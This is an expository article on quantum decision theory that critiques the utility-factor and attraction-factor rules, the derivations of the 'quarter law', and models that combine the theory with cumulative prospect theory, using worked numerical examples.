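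Researchers who apply the theory to gambles don't assign numbers to the arrow or the grid. They calculate $f$ from the values of the options and give $q$ a standard size and a sign.

### How large is the utility factor?

The simplest formula makes the utility factor proportional to the value of the option:

$$f(\pi_1) = \frac{U_1}{U_1 + U_2}$$

Favre and colleagues use expected values for $U$. Luce's ratio rule then gives a 40% chance of CHF 50 a factor of 20/(20 + 10) ≈ 0.67 against a sure CHF 10, so two thirds of people would take the gamble if interference played no part. When both options have negative values, Yukalov and Sornette use the inverses instead, so the larger loss gets the smaller factor. Expected losses of 10 and 30 give factors of 0.75 and 0.25.

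Yukalov and Sornette (2018), in *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory*, give a more general form for positive values:

$$f(\pi_1) = \frac{U_1 e^{\beta U_1}}{U_1 e^{\beta U_1} + U_2 e^{\beta U_2}}$$

The belief parameter $\beta$ measures how firmly the person believes that the experimenter has posed the problem correctly. At $\beta = 0$ the formula reduces to the ratio rule, and at very large $\beta$ everyone takes the option with the higher value. In the example with a sure CHF 10, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 per franc raises the gamble's factor from 0.67 to 0.84.

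They derive the formula by finding the probabilities that depart as little as possible from the ratio rule while keeping a given average utility. Starting the calculation from equal probabilities would instead produce the logistic rule of logit-CPT. They reject that starting point because it ignores how good or bad the options are, whereas an extremely valuable option should have a factor near one from the outset. Favre and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, as in earlier applications, rather than fitting it.

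The 2018 rule fails when one option has a positive expected value and the other a negative one, because it uses the value of the first and the inverse of the second's magnitude. For values of +10 and −10 francs, the first option gets a factor of 10/(10 + 0.1) ≈ 0.99. If the same money is counted in hundreds of francs, the values are +0.1 and −0.1, and the factor becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 10) ≈ 0.01. Changing the unit therefore reverses which option has the higher factor, although Yukalov and Sornette describe the rule as independent of the unit. *Quantification of emotions in decision making* (Yukalov, 2022) avoids the problem by first adding a minimal amount of available wealth to both values, which makes them positive.

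### Which option does interference favour?

With two options, the alternation law means that if interference raises the probability of one, it lowers the probability of the other. To predict which option becomes less likely, *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2008) relies on a principle of aversion to uncertainty and loss, under which interference lowers the probability of the more uncertain or more harmful option. This principle is enough to make the prediction for a gambler who has not heard the result of a bet. Gambles with stated odds also require a definition of which option is more uncertain, and that definition has changed twice.

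The rule from 2014, which Favre and colleagues use, multiplies two ratios. One is the largest gain in the first option divided by the largest gain in the second. The other is the chance of the worst outcome in the second option divided by the chance of the worst outcome in the first. If the product exceeds 1, the first option has a positive $q$. As an exception, the second ratio is set to zero when the second option is a sure amount, so a gamble compared with a sure gain always has a negative $q$.

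Without the exception, the product in the running example would be 50/20 × 1/0.6 ≈ 4.2, and the gamble would be the attractive option. The exception also makes the answer depend on the order of the options, and the rule gives the intended result only if the gamble comes first. If the sure CHF 20 comes first, the product is 20/50 × 0.6/1 = 0.24, so the sure amount gets a negative $q$ as well, which contradicts the alternation law.

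In 2018, Yukalov and Sornette replaced this rule with a score for each option:

$$a = \sum_i x_i\, 10^{\,p_i}$$

The option with the higher score has the positive $q$. The outcome probability is in the exponent because neuroscience research suggests that people attend more to probabilities than to payoffs. The base is 10 because of the decimal system, but Yukalov and Yukalova (2026) use 30 in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*. They assume that a payoff with a probability of 3/4 stops being the more attractive option exactly when another option offers ten times as much at a tenth of the probability, and they solve for the base that makes the two scores equal.

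The change matters when the prize is unlikely. In each row below, the gamble for CHF 50 has the same expected value as the sure amount, so the utility factor is 0.5.

| Chance of CHF 50 | Sure amount | More attractive: 2014 rule | More attractive: score with 10 | More attractive: score with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | CHF 20 | Sure amount | Sure amount | Sure amount |
| 5% | CHF 2.50 | Sure amount | Gamble | Sure amount |
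| 2% | CHF 1 | Sure amount | Gamble | Gamble |

The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, and so preferred it to a sure 5 dollars. Of the three rules, only the score with 10 gives the right sign here.

Yukalov and Yukalova judge the attractiveness of options described in words by features that people generally regard as positive, such as cooperation or the avoidance of uncertainty. Modellers could disagree about which feature matters most in a given problem.

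### Where does the 1/4 come from?

The quarter law gives the attraction factor an average size of 1/4 when one has no information beyond the options themselves. Favre and colleagues present the usual derivation. Since $p$ and $f$ both lie between 0 and 1, $q$ lies between −1 and 1. With no other information, they treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a constant density of 1/2. They then integrate over the positive values:

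$$q_+ = \int_0^1 q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\, dq = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

By symmetry, the average over the negative half is −1/4. Quantum decision theory predicts that the average $q$ is 1/4 for the more attractive option and −1/4 for the less attractive one.

However, this integral is not the average of the positive values. The chance that $q$ is positive is only 1/2, and an average over the positive cases has to be divided by that chance, which gives 1/2. The average size over the whole range is the same:

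$$\int_{-1}^{1} |q| \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\, dq = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In 1,000 random draws, about 500 would be positive, with an average of 0.5 and a total of 250. The published figure of 0.25 comes from dividing that total by all 1,000 draws rather than by the 500 positive ones.

Favre and colleagues point out that several other distributions also produce 1/4, and regard this as a sign that the result is general. In all of them, sizes near 0 and near 1 are equally likely, so the average size of $q$ is 1/2, and the missing division halves this to 1/4.

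The 2011 paper, *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, does not contain this error, but its two derivations have other weaknesses. The first starts from the interference term, which is twice the cosine times the square root of the product of four probabilities. Yukalov and Sornette assume that the size of the cosine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it averages 1/2. They also set each of the four probabilities to 1/2, so the square root is 1/4 and the term is 2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4. But putting average probabilities into the square root does not give the average of the square root. Averaging the whole expression over evenly spread probabilities, with the two event probabilities adding up to one, gives π/18, or about 0.17.

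The second derivation works directly with the size of $q$, which lies between 0 and 1. It gives equal weight to two cases, one where $q$ is always zero and one where every size is equally likely. Their averages are 0 and 1/2, so the mixture averages 1/4. The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the theory requires these two cases or equal weights. If $q$ always had size 1 in the first case, the same method would give 3/4.

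The factor of two reappears in later versions. In *Inconclusive quantum measurements*, Yukalov and Sornette offer what they call "probably the simplest" derivation. They represent each option by two spikes, one at $q$ and one at $-q$, which gives the distribution a total weight of 2, but they state that it is 1. With the correct weight, their calculation also gives 1/2.

The 2018 paper replaces the fixed quarter with a value that depends on how many of the choices are hard. If $\nu$ is the fraction of choices in which the two utility factors are nearly equal, then

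$$\bar q = \frac{1 + \nu}{6}$$

This ranges from 1/6 if none of the choices are hard to 1/3 if all of them are. For 14 choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, 9 of them hard, the formula gives 0.274, close to the average size of 0.275 in the data. But the formula again integrates over the positive half of the distribution without dividing by that half's probability. The true average size under the distribution that Yukalov and Sornette chose is $(1+\nu)/3$, or 0.55. For two equally valued options, that would give the less attractive one a choice probability of −0.05.

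The threshold for "nearly equal" is also a problem because it depends on the units. Yukalov and Sornette look for a difference that stays the same when raised to any power. The number 1 has this property, and because they measure differences in percent, they set the threshold at 1%. If they wrote the differences as fractions, the same argument would set it at 100%. All 14 problems would then be hard, and the formula would predict 1/3.

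There is a sound argument for 1/4 when two options have equal value. Then $f$ is 0.5, and $q$ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 to keep $p$ between 0 and 1. If all values in that range are equally likely, the average size of $q$ is 1/4. The usual derivation spreads $q$ over a range twice as wide, half of which is impossible for such a pair, and the missing division happens to cancel this mistake.

The 2026 derivation by Yukalov and Yukalova is similar to this argument. It places $q$ between $-f$ and $1-f$, takes the midpoints of the negative and positive parts of that range, and sets $f$ to 1/2 on the grounds that nothing is known about it. This gives −1/4 and +1/4. But a person applying the theory always knows $f$ from the ratio rule. With $f = 0.8$ the midpoints are −0.4 and +0.1, so the argument does not support a universal 1/4.

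The derivations also do not specify whose $q$ they describe. Favre and colleagues treat it as a random quantity that varies between people and over time. If 100 people had independent values spread evenly between −1 and 1, positive and negative values would mostly cancel, and the group average would typically be about 0.05 in size. A group can show an attraction factor of 1/4 only if its members' values tend to have the same sign on a given problem. That is plausible, since most people dislike the same gambles, but it does not follow from total ignorance about $q$.

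For more than two options, Yukalov and Sornette rank the options by attractiveness and space the attraction factors equally. With three options, the factors are 3/8, 0 and −3/8, so their average absolute value stays at 1/4. If the three options have equal values, each has a utility factor of 1/3, and the least attractive one gets a probability of 1/3 − 3/8, or about −0.04. Yukalov and Yukalova warn that $f + q$ has to stay between 0 and 1, so these values cannot apply here without adjustment.

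The number 1/4 is therefore a reasonable default when two options have similar value, and a convention in other cases. It has stayed the same even though the assumptions behind it have changed several times.

### A worked prediction

For a 40% chance of CHF 50 against a sure CHF 20, both expected values are 20, so $f$ is 0.5 whatever the belief parameter. All three sign rules give the gamble a negative $q$. The quarter law sets its size, and

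$$p(\text{gamble}) = 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$$

The theory predicts that 25% of people take the gamble over the sure amount. In the Swiss data, participants took the gamble in about 21% of such choices, so the measured attraction factor was −0.29.

An option can be more useful but less popular. With $q = -0.25$, most people refuse the gamble unless its utility factor exceeds 0.75. If the sure amount were CHF 10, the gamble's $f$ would be 0.67 and the predicted share choosing it would be 42%, even though it has twice the expected value.

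That last figure uses the 2014 sign rule, which Favre and colleagues present only for options of similar value. The 2018 score applies to any pair, but with it the predicted share jumps abruptly. The gamble scores 50 × 10^0.4 ≈ 125.6 and a sure amount scores ten times its value, so the sign flips at about CHF 12.56. The predicted share taking the gamble is 86% when the sure amount is CHF 12.55 and 36% when it is CHF 12.57. Real acceptance rates change gradually, as they did for Mosteller and Nogee's participant. A sign rule combined with a fixed size cannot produce this gradual change because it ignores how much more attractive one option is.

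### Can the theory be wrong?

Yukalov and Sornette's main argument for the theory is that, unlike prospect theory, it makes numerical predictions without fitted parameters. The 2018 paper calculates the utility factor from expected values, the sign of the attraction factor from the score, and its size from the formula with $\nu$.

One pair of Kahneman and Tversky's problems is a version of the Allais paradox. In the first, people choose between a sure 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second problem removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options. The utility factors are close to 0.5 in both problems. With payoffs in thousands, the gamble in the first problem scores 16.3 against 24 for the sure amount, so $q$ is negative. The predicted share of people choosing the gamble is 23%, and Kahneman and Tversky observed 18%. In the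 second problem, the option with the larger prize scores 5.35 against 5.25, so the predicted share choosing it rises to 78%, and the observed share was 83%. (Yukalov and Sornette mistakenly print 16.57 in place of 5.35, but this does not affect the sign.) Across all 14 problems, the predicted sign was right every time and the median error was 0.07.

These are real predictions in that they could have been wrong. In one problem about losses, the predicted share was 21% and the observed share was 42%. But Yukalov and Sornette wrote the sign rule almost forty years after Kahneman and Tversky published the data. Kahneman and Tversky had also selected problems where choices conflict with expected utility theory, so in most of them the options have nearly equal expected values but a large majority chose the same one. With $f$ near 0.5 and majorities of 65% to 92% in almost every problem, the measured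 $q$ must be large, so these problems cannot show whether 1/4 is typical of choices in general.

The most serious objection concerns how researchers measure $q$. They subtract the utility factor from the observed share:

$$q = p - f$$

In the worked example, a share of 5% would give $q = -0.45$ and a share of 60% would give $q = +0.10$. Any share corresponds to some permitted value of $q$. The alternation law does not rule out any result either, because the two observed shares always add up to one and so do the two utility factors, so the two differences cancel whatever people choose. An experiment can test the theory only if the size and sign of $q$ are fixed beforehand.

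Yukalov and Sornette recognised this in 2011, when they wrote that interference terms merely fitted to particular experiments "would have no scientific value". They offered the alternation law and the quarter law as the remedy. But even the quarter law is a weak test if researchers check only the average size of $q$. If a person always takes the option with the higher expected value, as the oldest classical theory recommends, $p$ is 1 or 0, so the size of $q$ is the smaller of $f$ and $1 - f$. That averages exactly 1/4 over choices whose utility factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so someone with no interference would satisfy the law. The average sizes of 0.27 and 0.22 that Yukalov and Yukalova report for two sets of gambles are therefore weak evidence for interference.

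The condition that nobody has prior information also makes it easy to explain away failed predictions. Favre and colleagues found average sizes of 0.17 and 0.21, depending on the method of averaging, with standard errors of about 0.01. They still count this as agreement because the predicted 0.25 lies within the much wider spread of individual results. They attribute the gap to an unrepresentative sample that therefore did not meet the condition, but no sample of real people would clearly meet it.

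Yukalov himself no longer relies on quantum theory for the formula. In his 2022 paper, he states $p = f + q$ as an axiom and notes that attraction factors can contain parameters adjusted to one set of problems, which limits their use for others. He and Yukalova call the assumption that the brain behaves in a quantum way "unjustified", and call it "senseless" to fit quantum parameters to an experiment in order to explain that same experiment. They defend the sum by arguing that emotion and reasoning act additively, that they involve different parts of the brain, and that $p$ has to reduce to $f$ when emotion has no effect. They argue that a product of $f$ and $q$ fails the last requirement because it goes to zero along with $q$. But a product would meet the requirement if the emotional multiplier equalled 1 in the absence of emotion, so the sum is not the only form that satisfies it.

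The ratio rule, the sign rule and the 1/4 give the same predictions with or without quantum theory, so their successes are not evidence for interference. The quantum derivation adds one restriction, that interference between two modes cannot move $p$ away from $f$ by more than the smaller of $f$ and $1 - f$. For an option with a utility factor of 0.1, the choice probability can therefore be at most 0.2, whereas the non-quantum version allows any value from 0 to 1.

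## How is quantum decision theory combined with prospect theory?

Quantum decision theory can use prospect theory, instead of the ratio of expected values, to calculate the utility factor $f$. Kovalenko and colleagues did this with logit-CPT. They also replaced the quarter law and the sign rule with a smooth formula for the attraction factor $q$. The predicted share of people taking a gamble therefore no longer drops from 86% to 36% when the sure alternative rises by 0.02 francs.

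The combination has no agreed name. "Quantum prospect theory" would suit it, but no paper seems to have that title, and Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum Probabilistic Models Revisited*, use the phrase for Yukalov and Sornette's own theory, regardless of what supplies $f$. Yukalov and Sornette's *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* often refers to prospect states and prospect probabilities, but these don't come from Kahneman and Tversky. Kovalenko and colleagues present their model as a parameterisation of quantum decision theory, and Ferro (2018), in *Horse-race between decision-making models*, calls it "CPT-based QDT". Fukuda (2026) joins the two subjects in a different way in *Mathematical Representation of Bias and Nudges Centered on Intangible Goods*, using quantum information theory to obtain a value function like prospect theory's.

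### The formula and its seven parameters

For a choice between gambles $A$ and $B$, the model is

$$p_A = f_A + \min(f_A, 1 - f_A)\,\tanh\big(a(U_A - U_B)\big), \qquad f_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\varphi(V_B - V_A)}}$$

$V$ is the value of a gamble in cumulative prospect theory. $U$ is a second, separate measure of the same gamble, and only $q$ uses it. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that equals 0 at 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. The second measure is an expected utility:

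$$U = \sum_i p_i\left(1 - e^{-\eta(100 + x_i)}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a payoff and $p_i$ its stated probability. Economists call this form constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) because a person's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. The 100 is the money participants received at the start. Payoffs ran from −100 to 100, so the worst result left a participant with nothing. According to Ferro, the real stakes were a tenth of these amounts, with an endowment of 10 euros.

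Kovalenko and colleagues pooled the first-session answers of all 142 participants and chose the parameter values that made those answers most probable.

| Parameter | What it controls | logit-CPT alone | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Curvature of the value function, for gains and losses alike | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| $\lambda$ | How much more a loss counts than an equal gain | 1.11 | 1.02 |
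| $\gamma$ | Curvature of Prelec's weighting function | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| $\delta$ | Height of the weighting function | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| $\varphi$ | Steepness of the logistic rule | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| $\eta$ | How fast the utility in $q$ levels off as wealth grows | – | 0.05 |
| $a$ | How strongly a difference in that utility moves the choice | – | 1.47 |

Setting $a$ to zero reduces the model to logit-CPT. When Kovalenko and colleagues fitted individuals, they fixed $a$ and $\eta$ at the group values, so they fitted no more parameters per person than in logit-CPT.

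With $\eta = 0.05$, the utility of having 5 units is 0.22, of having 100 is 0.993, and of having 200 is almost exactly 1. Gains therefore have little effect on $q$. If neither gamble can lose money, their utilities differ by less than 0.007, and $q$ changes the choice probability by less than half a percentage point.

The starting amount of 100 has no effect on the predictions, although it looks like an assumption about how people think of their endowment. It multiplies every difference $U_A - U_B$ by the same factor, $e^{-100\eta}$, and changing $a$ can cancel that factor. With a starting amount of zero, an $a$ of about 0.01 would produce the same choices as 1.47 does now.

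Kovalenko and colleagues also fitted the model separately to the people who usually sided with the majority and to the quarter who did so less often. For the larger group, $a$ was 2.07 and $\eta$ was again 0.05. For the smaller group, $a$ was 0.61 and $\eta$ was 0.14, which confines $q$ to extreme losses. Losing 80 of the 100 units lowers utility by 6% of its scale when $\eta = 0.14$ and by 36% when $\eta = 0.05$.

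### One choice, step by step

One of the 91 pairs contained only losses. Gamble $A$ loses 8 with a probability of 66% and 95 with a probability of 34%. Gamble $B$ loses 42 with a probability of 93% and 30 with a probability of 7%. The expected loss is slightly smaller for $A$, at 37.58 against 41.16.

The prospect-theory part comes first. Since every payoff is a loss, the weighting starts from the worst one. Prelec's function turns 34% into a weight of 0.393 and 93% into 0.843, and the milder loss in each gamble gets the remainder. The value function turns losses of 95, 8, 42 and 30 into −23.62, −4.28, −13.45 and −10.66. So

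$$V_A = -(0.393 \times 23.62 + 0.607 \times 4.28) = -11.88$$

$$V_B = -(0.843 \times 13.45 + 0.157 \times 10.66) = -13.01$$

$$f_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.37(-13.01 + 11.88)}} = 0.603$$

On prospect theory's terms $A$ is the better gamble, and about 60% of people should take it. The attraction factor starts again from the payoffs. After losses of 8 and 95, a participant in $A$ has 92 or 5 units left, with utilities of 0.990 and 0.221. In $B$ they have 58 or 70 left, with utilities of 0.945 and 0.970. Then

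$$U_A = 0.66 \times 0.990 + 0.34 \times 0.221 = 0.729$$

$$U_B = 0.93 \times 0.945 + 0.07 \times 0.970 = 0.947$$

$$q_A = 0.397 \times \tanh\big(1.47 \times (0.729 - 0.947)\big) = 0.397 \times (-0.310) = -0.123$$

The predicted share is $p_A = 0.603 - 0.123 = 0.480$. The possible loss of 95 turns a moderate preference for $A$ into a slight preference for $B$. Logit-CPT alone, with its own fitted values, gives 0.586. In this pair and three others, the majority changed sides between the two sessions, so the true share was probably close to a half. The combined model's prediction is closer to that, but a single pair is weak evidence.

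### Which steps come from quantum theory?

The derivation begins as the one by Favre and colleagues does, with two hidden modes for each gamble. Kovalenko and colleagues leave the content of the modes open, though they mention belief and disbelief as a possibility. If the modes contribute $f_{A1}$ and $f_{A2}$ to the utility factor, the two-path formula gives

$$q_A = 2\sqrt{f_{A1} f_{A2}}\,\cos\Delta_A$$

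where $\Delta_A$ is the angle between the two paths, which they call the uncertainty angle. Together with the alternation law, this yields the limit $\min(f_A, 1 - f_A)$ on the size of $q_A$.

The quantum formalism gives only this limit. The next line of the derivation replaces the limit with an equality, $q_A = \min(f_A, 1 - f_A)\cos\Delta_A$. For the option with the smaller utility factor, this is correct only if both modes contribute equally. If they contribute 90% and 10% of $f_A$, the square root shrinks and interference can reach only 60% of the limit. The equality still works as notation, because any permitted $q$ can be written as the limit multiplied by some number between −1 and 1, but when the contributions are unequal that number is no longer the cosine of the angle between the paths.

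Kovalenko and colleagues next replace the cosine with $\tanh(a(U_A - U_B))$ to add information about the gambles without adding many parameters. Tanh is convenient because it stays between −1 and 1 and changes sign when $A$ and $B$ swap places, so the alternation law holds automatically. However, nothing in the Hilbert space (the space containing the arrows) connects an angle to a difference in utility. Tanh also only rises as its argument grows, whereas a cosine rises and falls.

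The CARA utility is also a modelling choice, which they made because some of the gambles involve large losses. Logit-CPT is another, which they describe as a natural candidate for $f$. They acknowledge that their study tests these two choices jointly, and they recommend trying others. In *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory*, Zhang and Kjellström (2021) use the same structure with a different $q$ and say that nobody can determine the exact formula for the angle.

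### What prospect theory hands over

Adding $q$ to the model lowers the loss-aversion parameter from 1.11 to 1.02. Kovalenko and colleagues interpret this to mean that the attraction factor now accounts for aversion to large losses that prospect theory accounted for before. Both numbers are far below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, and the table of estimates gives no margins of error, so the fall by itself is not strong evidence.

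The transfer is easier to see in the predictions. Suppose a person can either accept or refuse a bet with an even chance of winning or losing some stake. The fitted values imply the following.

| Stake | Attraction factor of the bet | Share accepting, combined model | Share accepting, logit-CPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 49% | 48% |
| 50 | −0.02 | 46% | 43% |
| 75 | −0.10 | 39% | 40% |
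| 100 | −0.30 | 18% | 38% |

Logit-CPT predicts that people are mildly reluctant to bet at all stakes, because $\lambda$ multiplies every loss by the same number. The combined model predicts that they are almost neutral about small bets and strongly averse to a bet that could lose them everything.

Every payoff in the worked pair is a loss, so the parameter $\lambda$ cannot favour one gamble over the other, and the curvature of the value function matters instead. The function flattens as losses grow, so losing 95 is only about 1.8 times as bad as losing 42, and prospect theory therefore predicts that people will gamble to avoid a probable loss. Under the CARA utility, losing 95 is 16 times as bad as losing 42. The combined model thus describes one person with two opposite attitudes to the same loss. In Ferro's formulas, that person also weights probabilities in $f$ but not in $q$.

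The new formula also no longer follows the quarter law. For a 40% chance of CHF 50 against a sure CHF 20, the older version had $f = 0.5$ and $q = -0.25$. The fitted model, with francs as units, gives $f = 0.36$ and $q = -0.001$ for the same choice. Almost all of the predicted dislike of this gamble now comes from prospect theory rather than interference. The attraction factor therefore depends on what the modeller has already put into $f$, so an experiment can't measure it as a fixed property of the choice.

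### Other ways to fill in the two factors

Ferro kept the formula for $q$ and replaced prospect theory in $f$ with rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. Ferro, Kovalenko and Sornette (2021), in *Estimation and Comparison Between Rank-Dependent Expected Utility, Cumulative Prospect Theory*, later published the comparison. Rank-dependent utility has decision weights like those of cumulative prospect theory, but it values a person's final wealth instead of gains and losses. For a gamble with a better payoff $x_1$ and a worse payoff $x_2$,

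$$V = w(p_1)\,v(100 + x_1) + \big(1 - w(p_1)\big)\,v(100 + x_2)$$

Ferro dropped the reference point and $\lambda$, so losing 42 means ending up with 58. Ferro made this change because researchers outside the laboratory may not know what a person counts as a gain. In a laboratory, the reference point is usually taken to be zero.

Ferro fitted the same answers with the same formula for $q$ but two different utility functions for $v$, and the estimates of $a$ differed greatly. With a one-parameter power function, $a$ was −0.08. A negative $a$ means that $q$ favours the gamble with the lower CARA utility, usually the one with the larger possible loss, though here the effect is at most about four percentage points. With a more flexible two-parameter function, $a$ was 2.13, which restores the aversion to large losses. Ferro suggests that the negative value may be a sign of irrational behaviour.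 A simpler explanation is that $q$ compensates for errors in $f$, which differ between the two utility functions.

The flexible function also behaved oddly without $q$, encouraging risk-taking only for losses of more than 38 units. Adding $q$ lowered that boundary to 8, close to prospect theory's reference point of zero. With the attraction factor accounting for the fear of ruin, the utility factor moved towards prospect theory's shape for losses, even though it had no built-in reference point. The prospect-theory version still fitted the group as a whole better, but Ferro and colleagues found that the rank-dependent models described more of the individuals.

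Zhang and Kjellström changed $q$ instead. They used data in which people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, nearly always with equal expected values, under a time limit of one or three seconds. The sure amount appeared either as "Keep 40" or as "Lose 60" out of 100 points. Participants also had to reach a minimum score in some blocks to keep their earnings. The utility factor uses a power value function, Prelec's weighting function and the logistic rule, but it treats every payoff as a gain. Zhang and Kjellström point out that this is not cumulative prospect theory. All the effects of framing, which a prospect theorist would explain by a shift in the reference point, go into the attraction factor:

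$$q_A = \min(f_A, 1 - f_A)\,\tanh\big(a(T_A - T_B)\big)$$

The score $T$ of each option is the sum of three terms. The framing term lowers the appeal of the riskier option when the sure amount appears as a gain and raises it when the sure amount appears as a loss, and a shorter time limit strengthens this effect. The memory term, if its fitted coefficient is positive, favors the riskier option after a win and the safer one after a loss. The third term is meant to capture the need for points. Zhang and Kjellström fitted the coefficients separately for each person, with a penalty on large values to limit overfitting.

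The need term does not work as described. It includes the gap between a player's current score and the target, on the idea that a large gap encourages gambling. But the gap is the same for the gamble and the sure amount, so it cancels when the formula subtracts one option's score from the other's, leaving only the riskiness of the gamble. Any improvement from this term must therefore come from a general liking or dislike of risk, unless the program differs from the printed equations.

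In this model, $q$ stands for framing, time pressure, memory and need, while in the model of Kovalenko and colleagues it stands for the fear of large losses. Quantum decision theory allows both because it has no rule for which influences belong in $f$ and which in $q$.

### Would a classical term of the same form be a different theory?

Kovalenko and colleagues write that the approach can be restated without quantum terminology. Their own formula, for example, gives the same choice probabilities as a person who is sometimes in an ordinary mood and sometimes in a cautious one. In the ordinary mood, the person chooses as logit-CPT predicts. In the cautious mood, they choose the option with the higher CARA utility twice as often as in the ordinary mood, or always if doubling would exceed 100%. The chance of the cautious mood is $|\tanh(a(U_A - U_B))|$.

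In the worked pair, the cautious mood has a probability of 0.31. The person takes $B$ with a probability of 0.397 in the ordinary mood and 0.794 in the cautious one. The overall probability of $B$ is therefore 0.69 × 0.397 + 0.31 × 0.794 = 0.52, which leaves 0.48 for $A$, as before. The two calculations agree for every pair of gambles, because doubling the smaller probability is another way of writing the limit on $q$. The mood model has no amplitudes or interference, yet no set of choice frequencies could distinguish it from the quantum version.

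Still, few psychologists would think of the doubling rule unprompted. The quantum derivation gives a reason for the limit $\min(f, 1 - f)$, and a classical modeller who wanted to include the fear of ruin would more naturally put it inside the logistic rule:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\varphi(V_B - V_A) + b(U_B - U_A)}}$$

This is a different theory with the same number of parameters. If $b$ is 2.29, it matches the combined model's prediction of 0.48 for the worked pair. For a pair with the same difference in CARA utility but a utility factor of 0.9, it predicts 0.845, while the combined model predicts 0.869. A large enough experiment could detect gaps this small. Kovalenko and colleagues compared their model only with plain logit-CPT, which has no second utility, so their comparison cannot separate the benefit of an interference term from the benefit of a second utility function that penalizes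 large losses.

Resolving the hidden modes could distinguish a quantum model from other explanations. If the modes are trust and doubt about the experiment, as in the work of Favre and colleagues, asking people to settle that question before they choose should remove the interference. In the worked pair, the share taking $A$ should then rise from 48% to about 60%. By contrast, people who are afraid of losing 95 should still be afraid after deciding that the experimenter is honest. But an experimenter who does not know what the modes are does not know which question to ask.

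## Why does the predicted quantum effect shrink as probabilities approach zero or one?

The hidden modes limit how far interference can move a choice probability, and this limit shrinks as the classical part of that probability approaches zero or one. But a choice between gambles involves several probabilities, and the effect of an extreme value depends on which probability is extreme.

| Probability near 0 or 1 | Example | Must interference shrink? |
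|---|---|---|
| Utility factor $f$ | The gamble is worth a hundredth of the sure amount | Yes, in proportion to $f$, for a fixed number of modes |
| Event probability $b$ | A gambler awaiting a result has a 1% chance of having won | Yes, but slowly, as the square root of $b$ |
| Outcome probability | The gamble pays 5,000 with a probability of 1% | No |

### The utility factor

Take a choice between $A$ and $B$ in which the hesitation has two modes, such as trust and doubt about the experiment. Let $f$ be the utility factor of $A$, and let $x$ be the share of $f$ that comes from the path through trust. The paths have classical probabilities $xf$ and $(1-x)f$, so the two-path formula gives

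$$q_A = 2\sqrt{xf\,(1-x)f}\,\cos\Delta_A = 2f\sqrt{x(1-x)}\,\cos\Delta_A$$

The cosine is at most 1 in size. The square root is at most 1/2, a value it reaches when both paths contribute equally. The size of $q_A$ therefore cannot exceed $f$. The same steps for $B$, whose utility factor is $1-f$, show that the size of $q_B$ cannot exceed $1-f$. Under the alternation law $q_A$ and $q_B$ have equal sizes and opposite signs, so both limits apply to each of them:

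$$|q_A| \le \min(f,\ 1-f)$$

Kovalenko and colleagues derived this limit in 2023. Earlier papers on quantum decision theory had restricted $q$ only to the range from −1 to 1.

Part of the limit comes from ordinary probability, not quantum theory. In 2022, Yukalov showed that $-f \le q \le 1-f$ because $p$ and $f$ are both ordinary probabilities, so the same bound applies to every theory that writes $p$ as $f$ plus a correction $q$. Near $f = 0$, this bound limits only negative interference, and the mode structure limits positive interference. Near $f = 1$, the bound limits positive interference and the mode structure limits negative interference.

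Two-mode interference therefore sets a testable limit: the share of people who choose an option cannot be more than twice its utility factor. If $f = 0.1$ and 35% of people choose the option, two-mode interference cannot explain the result. The test works only if the experimenter fixes the formula for $f$ beforehand, since a different formula could raise $f$ to 0.2 and remove the conflict.

The effect shrinks in absolute terms but not in relative terms. With $f = 0.01$, interference can move the choice probability by at most one percentage point, which is enough to double it or reduce it to zero. If a classical model predicts that 10,000 of a million customers will buy a product, two-mode interference allows any number from 0 to 20,000. The effect is also harder to detect at extreme probabilities. At the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 30 choices for an 80% chance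 of detecting a shift from 50% to 75%, but about 980 for a shift from 1% to 2%.

The predicted effect shrinks as $f$, not the observed share $p$, approaches zero or one. Suppose 95% of people choose an option. The two-mode limit allows any $f$ between 0.475 and 0.975, so $q$ could be as large as 0.475. A nearly unanimous choice can therefore result from a classical tie with strong interference, or from a large difference in value with almost no interference.

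Yukalov and Sornette (2008), in *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory*, overlook this distinction when they argue that interference cannot occur without uncertainty. They consider a person whose state of mind coincides with the state of one prospect, so that choosing it is certain. They conclude that there is no interference, but their own formulas imply otherwise if that state consists of two equally weighted parts. The classical part of the probability is then 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, and interference supplies the other 0.5 because the amplitudes reinforce each other completely.

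### More than two modes

Nothing in quantum decision theory fixes the number of modes at two. A person might trust the experimenter but doubt their own arithmetic, or trust both, or neither. The 2008 paper gives the formula for any number of modes, in which every pair contributes its own interference term:

$$q = \sum_{j<k} 2\cos\Delta_{jk}\,\sqrt{p_j\,p_k}$$

Here $p_j$ is the classical probability of the path through mode $j$, and these probabilities add up to $f$. The sum is largest when all $M$ modes contribute equally and all the phases agree. Each path then has probability $f/M$, so each pair adds $2f/M$. There are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, which gives a total of $(M-1)f$. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, the upper limit is

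$$q \le \min\big((M-1)f,\ 1-f\big)$$

This limit matches the earlier one for two modes, but with more modes it allows an unpromising option to be chosen much more often. For $f = 0.01$, the highest possible choice probability is 2% with two modes, 10% with ten modes and 100% with a hundred.

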